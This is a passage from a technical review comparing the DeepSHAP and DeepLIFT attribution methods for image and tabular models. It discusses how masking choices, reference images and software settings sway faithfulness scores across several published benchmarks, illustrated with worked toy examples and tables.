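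The Sensitivity-n result for the three-feature game depends entirely on n. Removing single features lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.4, and these drops have a correlation of −1 with the Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Removing pairs gives a correlation of +1. Using the single-feature drops (0, 0, 0.4) as the attributions instead gives a correlation of +1 for single features and −1 for pairs.

### Opposite results from Deletion and Insertion

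Ranking scores have no such link to the Shapley value. In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 are substitutes, so removing only one of them leaves the output at 1.4, while removing only feature 3 lowers it to 1.0. If Deletion stops after one step, the Shapley order scores worse than an order that starts with feature 3. After one step of Insertion, the Shapley order scores better, because feature 1 alone produces an output of 1 and feature 3 alone produces only 0.4.

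The number of steps also matters. The table lists the outputs over all three steps.

| Order | Outputs during Deletion | Mean (lower is better) | Outputs during Insertion | Mean (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.13 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.4, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.27 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.07 |

Over the full run, the Shapley order is best on Deletion, but the order 1, 3, 2 is best on Insertion and worst on Deletion. Removing both substitutes early helps destroy the evidence, but only one is needed to rebuild the output, so the next step should add something new. A method can therefore do well on one score and poorly on the other even if its attributions contain no error. Photographs contain a lot of this kind of redundancy.

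*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) found the same weakness with a score similar to Insertion. The score is computed by revealing features in order of attribution and adding up the gaps between the full output and the output expected from the features revealed so far. One of the paper's models is f(x) = 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. At the input (1, −2), the output is −0.5. The expected output is 2.1 given only x₁, a gap of 2.6, and −3.8 given only x₂, a gap of 3.3. The best order therefore starts with x₁, but the conditional Shapley values are 2.7 for x₁ and −3.2 for x₂, which put x₂ first by absolute size.

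Kwon and Zou found more such inputs when the correlation was higher. They attribute the failure to the Shapley value giving equal weight to contributions at every group size, even if some sizes are more informative. Their alternative learns the weights from data but gives up completeness. They analyzed conditional rather than marginal values, but the three-feature game shows that the problem can occur without correlation.

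*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a more optimistic claim. It writes ten faithfulness scores in a common form, four that use values and six that use rankings, and proves that one explanation can be optimal on all ten. The proof assumes that features can be given attributions whose sums rank all groups of features by their effect on the output. This is impossible in the three-feature game. Removing feature 3 has a larger effect than removing feature 2, so feature 3 needs the larger attribution. But removing features 1 and 2 has a larger effect than removing features 1 and 3, so feature 2 needs the larger attribution.

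Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network to produce explanations, and it got the highest overall scores on 12 tasks. They selected its training examples using the same ten scores, so the result shows that a network can learn to score well on them. It is weaker evidence that the explanations match what the explained model used.

### Masking and unfamiliar images

Most of these scores need a neutral value for masked pixels, and every common choice has a drawback. Replacing a pixel with the dataset's average colour hardly changes it if its colour was already similar. Random noise destroys more information but adds sharp specks that ordinary photographs don't contain. Blurring, which replaces a pixel with the average of its neighbours, looks more natural but may leave the information in place.

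In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for an ImageNet classifier. They recorded how much each mask lowered the network's output scores, and how far the masked images were from ordinary ones in the network's internal representation. The masks that removed information best also produced the images furthest from ordinary ones. For most masks, the network confidently predicted some class even when the mask covered the whole image. They propose computing a separate mask for each network, using an image that produces no activity in its second-to-last layer. They report that this mask improves the trade-off.

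Masking pixels can produce unnatural images, which make a drop in the model's output hard to interpret. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included randomly chosen pixels in a comparison of attribution methods, and attributes part of the drop under masking to the unnatural images rather than to lost information. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests comparing each method with a random order and with the best order that a brute-force search can find. This search is easy for small games but takes a lot of computation for photographs.

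A method can score well because the network is fragile. In tests on two image classifiers, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that the output fell by far the fastest at first with integrated gradients, but the fall then stalled. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes that fool a network without removing the object. A score based only on the early part of the test would favour integrated gradients.

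*AttributionLab* (2023) tested the problem in a controlled setting where the correct attributions were known. When the masks used a value that the network had not seen in training, rankings of the methods by faithfulness score agreed much less with rankings based on the correct attributions.

One remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which masks the top-ranked pixels in all training images, trains a new network on the masked images and measures the loss of accuracy. Masked images are then no longer unfamiliar inputs for the network being tested. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* rejects ROAR because it explains the data rather than the original network. In the three-feature game, if a network used only feature 1, a retrained network could switch to feature 2 and lose no accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that feature 1 had been unimportant. Retraining also does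 not guarantee that the masked area is uninformative, because a network can use the shape and position of a masked patch, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* also notes. Finally, ROAR requires a lot of computation and cannot score the map of a single image.

### When the mask matches the reference

Masking complicates comparing DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats how features are removed as one of three choices that define an explanation method. Computing a score by masking requires the same choice, and the score may favour methods that remove features in the same way.

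In a linear model, masking pixel i with the value r lowers the output by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − r), where βᵢ is the pixel's weight. This is the attribution DeepLIFT gives the pixel when r is the reference, so masking pixels in DeepLIFT's order gives the best possible Deletion score with that mask. For the same reason, DeepSHAP's attributions are optimal when the mask is the average of its reference set. A black mask therefore favours DeepLIFT with a black reference, and a mask of average values favours DeepSHAP, or DeepLIFT with the average image as its reference.

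The effect can also decide the result for a nonlinear model, such as ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the previous worked example. At the input (1, 1), DeepLIFT with the reference (0, 0) ranks x₁ first, while DeepSHAP with the references (0, 0) and (1, 0) ranks x₂ first. The table shows one step of Deletion with different masks.

| Values used as the mask | Output after masking x₁ | Output after masking x₂ | Winner |
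|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | DeepLIFT |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | DeepSHAP |
| Both in turn, outputs averaged | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The first row tests the game for the reference (0, 0), and the last row tests the marginal game. To test DeepSHAP by its own assumptions, a score would have to fill the masked pixels with values from each reference image and average the outputs, which the usual masks do not do.

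Picard and colleagues tested most directly how masks affect rankings. They proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and two perturbation methods are optimal on Deletion when the model is linear and the mask sets pixels to zero. If the mask instead adds random noise to the pixel, the change in output no longer depends on the pixel's original value, and they identify the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, as optimal. They then scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with several types of mask. The Deletion ranking changed strongly with the mask for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise treats the masking value as an important setting of any such score.

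Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues do not consider it more reliable. It accumulated 80% of its score while the images were still far from ordinary, whereas Deletion accumulated the same share on fairly normal images. They suspect that Insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly make a strange image resemble those the network was trained on.

These experiments show that the mask can change which method scores best, but they do not isolate the effect of matching the mask to the reference. A direct test would run DeepLIFT with several references and score each version with several masks. An older experiment unintentionally comes close to this test.

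### How far the scores agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, scored four attribution methods, including DeepSHAP, on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They also scored an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Their network had 86% test accuracy, ReLU units and no bias terms. Without biases, gradient times input gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT with a reference of zero, which was the average image in their data. The match may not be exact, because the network's normalisation layers can add constants.

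In a test that masked the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest when the mask was the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked highest when the mask was random colours. The match effect predicts this pattern, because the average colour was the implicit reference of gradient times input. But one network and two masks are weak evidence, and random colours also differ from the average in other ways.

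Masking the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a variant of LRP, did best, DeepSHAP came third and gradient times input last. A score on which an edge detector beats methods that examine the network is clearly not measuring only faithfulness. Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. First, edge-like maps give low attributions to large areas of even colour, and masking those areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, DeepSHAP and gradient times input assign negative attributions, so this order begins with pixels that supposedly count against the class. Masking those pixels should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left little room for a rise. On the 1,600 images with at most 80% confidence, both methods did better than a random order, as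 they should.

The scores were also inconsistent from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if a score ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest value they found was 0.48. An average over thousands of images can therefore be precise and still be a poor guide to which method is better for the next image. For DeepSHAP, they also found no correlation between Deletion and a score that masks one pixel at a time. They present these results as an illustration from one network, not a general law. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* later tested more datasets and found low correlations between most scores, but mostly high correlations between versions of the same score that used different masks.

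The choice of faithfulness scores may affect conclusions about DeepLIFT more than conclusions about DeepSHAP. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ranked up to 17 methods on images with a large set of faithfulness scores, across three datasets and three network architectures. They tested whether each method's ranks varied less between scores than random ranks would. DeepSHAP's ranks did so in 67% of the combinations of dataset and network, but DeepLIFT's did in only 22%. These percentages do not show that DeepSHAP is more faithful, because a method that every score ranked last would also have consistent ranks.

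Researchers are still correcting individual scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that tests on language models can penalise a method unfairly if its attributions cause the test to remove a different amount of information than it removes for other methods. The paper adjusts for the expected loss before comparing methods. Deletion tests on images partly avoid this problem by masking the same number of pixels for every method, but those pixels may still contain different amounts of information.

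## DeepSHAP against DeepLIFT on image datasets

Three studies have scored DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT on the same images, and their results differ on which method is better. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Arne Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP usually scored better on large photographs and DeepLIFT on handwritten digits. Klein and colleagues also ranked DeepSHAP higher on images, but DeepLIFT higher on three-dimensional data. Guo and colleagues ranked DeepLIFT higher on ImageNet, although they used some of the same datasets and network types as Klein and colleagues.

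### The main comparison

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight datasets. They used one network per dataset and chose its type by image size. The larger networks were ResNets, convolutional networks with skip connections.

| Datasets | Image size | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) | 28 × 28, greyscale | Two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units | At least 90% |
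| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers) | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet20 | At least 90%; for CIFAR-100, 90.6% counting the top five guesses |
| ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects), Places-365 (scenes) | 224 × 224, colour | ResNet18 | 89.1%, 91.6% and 83.7%, counting the top five guesses |

The scores for each method come from 256 images per dataset, all of which the network had classified correctly. The results therefore do not cover misclassified images, which are often the ones developers most want to explain.

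The study compared every method with a map of random numbers as a minimum standard. It used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the direction and relative size of the differences across images, and counted a result as significant if p was below 0.01. To compare the sizes of the advantages, it scaled each method's median difference from the random map so that the best method had a value of 1. DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT were very close on all eight datasets.

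Other methods differed more. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the large photographs, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and expected gradients did better on some scores, while KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM did better on others. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that this is because KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM produce less detailed maps. KernelSHAP gives one attribution to each segment of the image, and Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. For these scores, the choice between a detailed and a coarse map seems to matter more than the choice between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT.

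Because DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT performed so similarly, the researchers compared them directly on three of the datasets. For each score, they calculated DeepSHAP's win rate, the share of images on which it scored better than DeepLIFT. On ImageNet, the win rate was 60% to 80% for most scores. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the two methods was much smaller. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost all scores.

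### What the win rate leaves out

A win rate measures how often one method scores better than the other, but not by how much. The two cases below use invented numbers for ten images.

| | Images DeepSHAP wins | Margin of each win | Images DeepSHAP loses | Margin of each loss | Win rate | Mean gain per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 8 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.03 | 80% | 0.002 |
| Case B | 4 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.34 |

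DeepSHAP's win rate is higher in case A, but its gain is much larger in case B. If its losses in case A were 0.05 instead of 0.03, its average would be worse than DeepLIFT's despite the 80% win rate.

The ImageNet results look more like case A, since DeepSHAP won on most images although the two methods were about equally far from the random map. Gevaert and colleagues discuss only the opposite combination, a large difference in scores with a win rate just above 50%, and suggest that the method that needs less computation may then be the better choice. The same advice could apply when the win rate is high but the gains are tiny. However, most of the scores have no natural unit, so even with a measured gain of 0.002, a user could not tell whether the map had become more useful.

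DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several references, so a small improvement over DeepLIFT on most images is plausible. If each DeepLIFT map contains some noise that depends on its reference, averaging would remove a little of that noise for almost every image, though the pixels that stand out could remain the same.

With 256 images, a measured win rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and one of 80% has a margin of about 5. DeepSHAP's lead on ImageNet is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which images were selected. But these margins cover only variation between images. The experiments used one trained network per dataset, so they do not show whether the same method would win on another network trained on the same data.

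### The journal version and the missing references

Gevaert and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in 2024. Its abstract no longer names DeepSHAP and states only that methods with desirable theoretical properties do not always outperform methods that need less computation. The paper still compares DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT directly and describes the results on all three datasets in the same way. It adds that the researchers chose these two methods only to demonstrate their procedure for comparing methods, which may explain why they did not look for the cause of the differences between datasets.

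The new version replaces the Wilcoxon tests with paired t-tests, which test whether the mean difference is zero. It also calls the win rate the "Probability of Superiority" and adds three methods to the table, although the text still gives the number of methods as 14.

Another addition is a test that replaces all of a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the attribution maps. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT both passed this test on ImageNet, even with a strict limit of 0.05 on the rank correlation between the old and new maps. Passing is a minimum requirement, so this result does not help to choose between them.

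An appendix to the journal version repeats the ImageNet comparison with fewer scores. The researchers first ran all scores on 64 images, dropped those that ranked the methods too inconsistently, and then removed near-duplicates. DeepSHAP was still significantly better on most of the remaining scores, so the ImageNet result does not depend on the least consistent scores or on counting similar scores several times. The repeat does not independently confirm the result, because it used the same dataset and network.

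Neither version gives the reference used for DeepLIFT or the number of references used for DeepSHAP. This is a serious omission because the number of references affects both the computation required and the quality of the explanations. Readers cannot tell how much computation DeepSHAP needed for its wins on ImageNet, or whether more references would have changed the result on MNIST.

### How far the scores agree

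Winning on "most scores" is stronger evidence if the scores are independent. Gevaert and colleagues measured this by correlating the scores with one another. Most pairs of different scores had low correlations, which suggests that they measure different things. But Deletion was strongly correlated with IROF, which masks segments instead of pixels, and masking the most relevant pixels first gave largely the same information as masking the least relevant first.

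Changing the mask made less difference than changing the score. On ImageNet, the researchers repeated eight versions of the masking scores using average values, blurring and random values as masks. The correlations between masks ranged from 0.54 to 0.92. For Deletion with the most relevant pixels first, the average-value mask correlated at 0.87 with blurring and 0.85 with random values. Insertion depended more on the mask, with a correlation of 0.54 between average and random values.

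These high correlations do not rule out that the mask affects the comparison of DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT. Picard and colleagues found that the mask strongly changed the Deletion ranking of methods, whereas Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlations across images for one method at a time and then averaged over the methods. If the network's output for a photograph is very high to begin with, it may stay high under every mask. This can produce a high correlation even if the masks favour different methods.

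The researchers also found that most scores ranked the 14 methods inconsistently from image to image, as Tomsett and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10. Rankings were most consistent on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Impact Coverage, which uses an adversarial patch, and Max-Sensitivity, which measures robustness, were the most consistent scores, and Insertion was among the least.

For two methods and many images, we can convert a win rate w into Krippendorff's α, the measure of consistency that both studies used:

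α ≈ (2w − 1)²

DeepSHAP's win rates of 60% to 80% on ImageNet correspond to α values of only 0.04 to 0.36. An α of 0.65, the usual minimum for a reliable measure, would require a win rate of about 90%. So DeepSHAP can be reliably better on average over ImageNet even though DeepLIFT would often produce the better-scoring map for a single photograph.

### Why the datasets might differ

The three datasets in the direct comparison differ in image size, content and network, so the results do not show which of these matters. Image size alone is an unlikely explanation, because DeepLIFT had a clear lead on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, although their images are similar in size (784 and 1,024 pixels). Network depth does not explain everything either, because DeepSHAP had a clear lead only on ImageNet, although the ResNets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have similar depths (18 and 20 layers).

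The other five datasets could narrow down the cause. SVHN contains digits, like MNIST, but has the image size and network type of CIFAR-10. If DeepLIFT also won on SVHN, the subject of the images would be a more likely cause than the network. Win rates on Caltech-256 and Places-365 would show whether DeepSHAP's lead extends to other large photographs. Gevaert and colleagues scored both methods on all these datasets and published their results and trained networks, so calculating the missing win rates should take little work.

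Another possible explanation is MNIST's plain background. A blank image naturally represents the absence of a digit, so a single reference may be enough. With other digits as references, DeepSHAP also credits empty areas such as the centre of a 0. That credit may be correct, but a score based mainly on finding the strokes would miss it. Photographs have no such natural reference, so averaging over several references can help more. This explanation fits the results, but Gevaert and colleagues did not test it.

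The mask may also have favoured DeepLIFT on MNIST, because a score favours the method whose reference matches its mask. The main results use a mask of zero, which is the average pixel value after rescaling. The researchers computed both methods with Captum, an open-source software library. If they used a reference of zero for DeepLIFT, as Guo and colleagues did with the same library, the reference and the mask were identical. Infidelity would have had the same problem, because both versions of it also replace pixels with zero or with noise around zero.

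This match would hold on every dataset, so it cannot explain the split unless DeepSHAP's references also differ. On MNIST, the average of many digits is bright in the middle and black at the edges, whereas the mask is a uniform dark grey, about 0.13 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The following example uses a linear model that gives both pixels an invented weight of 2.

| Pixel | Brightness | Average brightness in the references | Drop in output when masked | DeepLIFT's attribution | DeepSHAP's attribution |
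|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke in the middle | 1 | 0.5 (invented) | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Empty corner | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0 |

DeepLIFT predicts both changes exactly because its reference is the same grey used for masking. DeepSHAP assigns the corner zero attribution, which is reasonable because that corner is empty in every digit. But masking turns the corner grey and changes the output, so DeepSHAP's zero counts as an error under this score.

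On ImageNet, objects appear in many positions and colours, so the average of many photographs is close to a uniform grey. DeepSHAP's average reference would nearly match the mask as well, and DeepLIFT would lose most of this advantage. The match between reference and mask could help to explain why DeepLIFT won on MNIST, but not why DeepSHAP won on ImageNet. This explanation is a conjecture, because the networks are not linear and DeepLIFT's reference is unknown. Researchers could test it by repeating the MNIST comparison with a black mask, or with masks taken from DeepSHAP's references.

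### The LATEC benchmark

LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, covers images, volumes (three-dimensional images) and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three networks for each. The image datasets are ImageNet, retinal scans (OCT) and aerial photographs (RESISC45). On each of them, Klein and colleagues explained two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, and a vision transformer, DeiT.

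Klein and colleagues ranked the methods on each of 11 faithfulness scores. For each score, they took a method's median result on every combination of dataset and network, then ranked the methods by the average of these medians. The table shows each method's mean rank across the 11 scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Data | Methods ranked | DeepSHAP's mean rank | DeepLIFT's mean rank | Scores on which DeepSHAP ranks higher |
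|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 9 of 11 |
| Volumes | 17 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 2 of 11 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 3 of 11 |

DeepSHAP had the best mean rank of all methods on images. This result, which comes from different networks and more datasets, supports the ImageNet result of Gevaert and colleagues. But ranks, like win rates, do not show how far apart two methods are.

The results on volumes are consistent with the idea that DeepLIFT does well when a blank reference is natural, since two of the three volume datasets contain shapes of adrenal glands or blood vessels surrounded by empty space. However, comparing volumes with images does not isolate the effect of the reference, because the networks and the number of dimensions also differ. The 11 scores on volumes are also not independent evidence, because three of them give the same ranking of all 17 methods. The argument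 about blank references is weaker for point clouds, whose features are coordinates rather than brightness values.

Klein and colleagues found that rankings changed little between datasets and networks within one type of data, but a lot between types. Gevaert and colleagues advise against applying results from one dataset to another. The two are compatible, because Gevaert and colleagues also saw few differences among their three sets of large photographs. Their warning applies most clearly to using MNIST results for photographs.

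On images, DeepLIFT ranked 7th on Infidelity and DeepSHAP 12th, although averaging maps should in theory improve this score. This could happen if DeepLIFT's single reference was well chosen, but it suggests that DeepSHAP's overall lead on images did not come from the effect of averaging on Infidelity.

LATEC also ranks the stability of the maps under small changes. DeepSHAP had the better mean rank on images (7.7 against 9.3) and point clouds (7.0 against 9.0), while DeepLIFT had the better one on volumes (8.2 against 9.8). For images, the two were nearly equal on Max-Sensitivity, with DeepLIFT second and DeepSHAP third.

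DeepLIFT did better than DeepSHAP on all three types of data in tests that reward maps for concentrating credit on few features. On images, its mean rank was 2.0, compared with 7.0 for DeepSHAP. This is probably because DeepLIFT gives a pixel no credit when it matches the single reference, while DeepSHAP uses several references and a pixel rarely matches them all. Klein and colleagues doubt that these tests measure how easily people understand a map, because the tests treat each pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels form a region.

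### Opposite rankings in the DeepFaith study

Guo and colleagues scored DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT when they evaluated DeepFaith, the neural network they trained to produce explanations. They followed LATEC in using ImageNet and the retinal scans with ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0 and DeiT. The table shows each method's mean rank among 15 methods across ten faithfulness scores.

| Dataset | Network | DeepSHAP | DeepLIFT |
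|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DeiT | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Retinal scans | DeiT | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Retinal scans | EfficientNet-B0 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Retinal scans | ResNet50 | 5.6 | 8.1 |

DeepLIFT thus ranked higher with all three networks on ImageNet, and DeepSHAP with two of the three on retinal scans. A detailed table in the appendix contradicts the main table by putting DeepSHAP ahead on ImageNet with DeiT, by 7.3 to 7.8, but it repeats the numbers for retinal scans with EfficientNet-B0, apparently by mistake.

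The mean ranks depend heavily on which other methods are in the comparison. On ImageNet with ResNet50, DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT each did better on five of the ten scores. DeepLIFT led by 0.164 on Insertion, and DeepSHAP led by 0.146 on IROF. These gaps are similar, but 10 other methods scored between the two on Insertion and only 3 on IROF, so DeepLIFT ranked 11 places above DeepSHAP on Insertion and only 4 places below it on IROF.

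The gaps are surprisingly wide, given that Gevaert and colleagues found the two methods nearly equal. The detailed results for ImageNet with EfficientNet-B0 suggest a possible cause. Guo and colleagues report IROF so that higher values are better, and their monotonicity correlation compares attributions with how much the output varies when parts of the image change.

| Score | Good result | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | LIME |
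|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | Low | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| IROF, most relevant first | High | 0.843 | 0.848 | 0.639 | 0.657 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | High | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.575 | 0.593 |
| Masking, least relevant first | High | 0.248 | 0.274 | 0.537 | 0.542 |
| Monotonicity correlation | High | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.890 | 0.921 |

DeepSHAP's results are almost the same as those of integrated gradients, while DeepLIFT's are close to LIME's. DeepLIFT should be the closer of the two to integrated gradients, because Guo and colleagues used a reference of zero for both methods, and Ancona and colleagues found that the two usually give highly correlated attributions. DeepSHAP's averaging over references could explain why it differs from DeepLIFT, but not why DeepLIFT differs from integrated gradients.

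A more likely cause is that the researchers' software treated negative attributions differently for different methods. Their framework requires attributions between 0 and 1, so signed attributions have to be converted. Suppose three parts of an image have the attributions 3, −2 and 0.1. The part with −2 is the least relevant if the conversion keeps the order, but the part with 0.1 is the least relevant if it takes absolute values. Masking the least relevant parts first therefore starts with a part that strongly affects the output under the first conversion, and with one that hardly affects it under the second.

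The pattern in the table is what we would expect if DeepLIFT's attributions had lost their signs and DeepSHAP's had kept them. Signed attributions should do well on Deletion, because the parts masked first support the class. Absolute values should do well when the least relevant parts are masked first, because those parts have little effect. They should also do well on the monotonicity correlation, because the output varies a lot whether a part raises or lowers it.

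With DeiT on retinal scans, the pattern reverses. DeepSHAP is better on Insertion (0.908 against 0.784) and the monotonicity correlation (0.810 against 0.182), while DeepLIFT is better on Deletion and IROF. Inconsistent handling of signs could explain this reversal too, but unsuitable propagation rules for DeiT's attention layers may also have affected the results.

The comparison with LATEC adds to the doubts. On Insertion, LATEC ranked DeepSHAP 2nd and DeepLIFT 6th over its image datasets, while Guo and colleagues ranked DeepLIFT 3rd and DeepSHAP 14th on ImageNet with ResNet50. Guo and colleagues used the software's default settings for DeepSHAP and do not describe its reference set, so the references could account for part of the difference. Running DeepSHAP with a single reference of zero would help check this. DeepSHAP is then the same calculation as DeepLIFT, so any remaining gap in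 scores would have to come from the software or the processing of the maps.

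## Results from tests with known answers and from other kinds of data

The image comparisons disagree partly because their scores depend on masks and software settings. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a network or dataset for which they know the correct attributions. However, these tests provide little evidence about averaging over references, because two of the benchmarks below gave DeepSHAP only one reference, which makes it the same calculation as DeepLIFT, and a third left DeepSHAP out. The tests are more useful for evaluating the propagation rules, which both methods share.

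### A network with hand-set weights

A dataset with known relevant features is not enough to test an explanation, because a trained network may solve the task in an unintended way. *AttributionLab* demonstrates this with two images, each with one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. A network learned to tell the images apart perfectly. It still did so when given only the edge objects, but could only guess when given only the central ones. A test that counted both objects as relevant would have penalised a correct explanation of this network.

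The researchers therefore set the weights of their networks by hand. In their main test, each image has four patches of different colours on a nearly black background with the red, green and blue values (20, 20, 20). About half of the pixels in each patch have the patch's colour, and the rest have the background colour. The network counts the pixels of each colour and predicts the most frequent one. It recognises a colour (R, G, B) with units that return 1 for one exact whole number and 0 for all others:

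C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 only if all three values match. A final softmax function turns the counts into probabilities, so pixels of the winning colour raise the predicted probability and pixels of the other patch colours lower it. The correct attributions are 1 for the winning colour, −1 for the other patch colours and 0 for the background.

The researchers first scale each attribution map to values between −1 and 1, then score it. Precision is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average absolute attribution of the relevant pixels. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a method fails the test if its F1 score is below 0.5. The researchers calculate the score once ignoring sign, then separately for positive and negative attributions.

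| Pixel | Correct attribution | Attribution in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Winning colour | 1 | 0.6 |
| Winning colour | 1 | −1 |
| Rival colour | −1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 0.1 |

If the signs are ignored, the map has an F1 score of 0.91, because nearly all of its attribution falls on the three relevant pixels. The score is 0.32 for positive attributions alone and 0 for negative ones alone.

DeepSHAP passed when the researchers ignored the signs of its attributions, but failed for both positive and negative attributions. It ranked fifth of eight methods on the F1 score for positive attributions. Its correlation on Sensitivity-n was negative, so pixels with larger attributions tended to affect the output in the wrong direction. The researchers found similar mixtures of positive and negative attributions on neighbouring pixels when they explained a trained ImageNet classifier. They conclude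 that DeepSHAP can locate relevant features but cannot reliably show the direction of their effect.

This conclusion applies at least as much to DeepLIFT, because the researchers ran DeepSHAP with a single all-black reference. Averaging over references therefore cannot have caused the sign errors, but the test does not show whether it would have removed them.

The black reference may have contributed to the errors. The researchers had added units that respond to any unfamiliar colour and send random signals to the rest of the network, to imitate how trained networks react to unusual inputs. Black is unfamiliar to this network, so these units are active for the reference and inactive for the image. Their random weights could produce positive or negative credit. This effect cannot explain all the errors, because it should also give credit to the background, and DeepSHAP mostly avoided doing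 that. But when the researchers removed the unfamiliar-colour effect, DeepSHAP rose from last to first of eight on Insertion and from sixth to second on Sensitivity-n.

The test was sensitive to the choice of reference. Integrated gradients failed with a black reference and passed with the true background colour, although the two colours look almost the same. Other images from the same dataset would have been promising references for DeepSHAP. On average, at least half of their pixels have the background colour, so they would often have provided the right comparison even if nobody knew what that colour was.

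A simpler test in the same work supports the idea that the reference matters. Its network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the count modulo 30. Black is the true background here, and DeepSHAP had almost perfect precision and recall. It also had the best possible scores on Insertion (0.975) and Deletion (0.025), as did integrated gradients and LRP. All the relevant pixels have the same positive effect, so the test could not reveal sign errors.

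### DeepLIFT and direct estimates of Shapley values

Small hand-built models let researchers test one kind of behaviour at a time. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) paired such models with artificial tables of data. They compared DeepLIFT with KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. For each behaviour, they also trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same data.

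Most tests used ten features and 1,000 examples, and the researchers repeated each test with five models. The table shows the mean squared error (lower is better) against the answers that Lee and colleagues consider correct, first for the hand-built model and then for the trained network.

| Behaviour | DeepLIFT | Shapley value sampling | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.002 |
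| One feature cancels another | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| A category changes another feature's weight | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.128 / 0.131 |
| A value of zero affects the output | 0.000 / 0.351 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 / 0.045 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 / 0.033 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.352 / 0.180 |

On the hand-built models, sampling was clearly better than DeepLIFT only when one feature cancelled another. For example, ReLU(x − 2c) is 0 both at the reference, where x and c are 0, and at the input, where both are 1, so the Rescale rule gives both features zero. The Shapley values are 0.5 for x and −0.5 for c, because x raises the output if it changes first and c then removes that gain. RevealCancel would also return these values. More references would help only if some of them activated the unit.

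Sampling's advantage disappeared on the trained networks, where DeepLIFT's error was 0.061 and sampling's was 0.068. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer of them block the signal completely. The error that looks most serious in a hand-built model may therefore matter less in a trained one. However, the trained networks did not reproduce the cancelling behaviour exactly, so the intended answers describe them less accurately.

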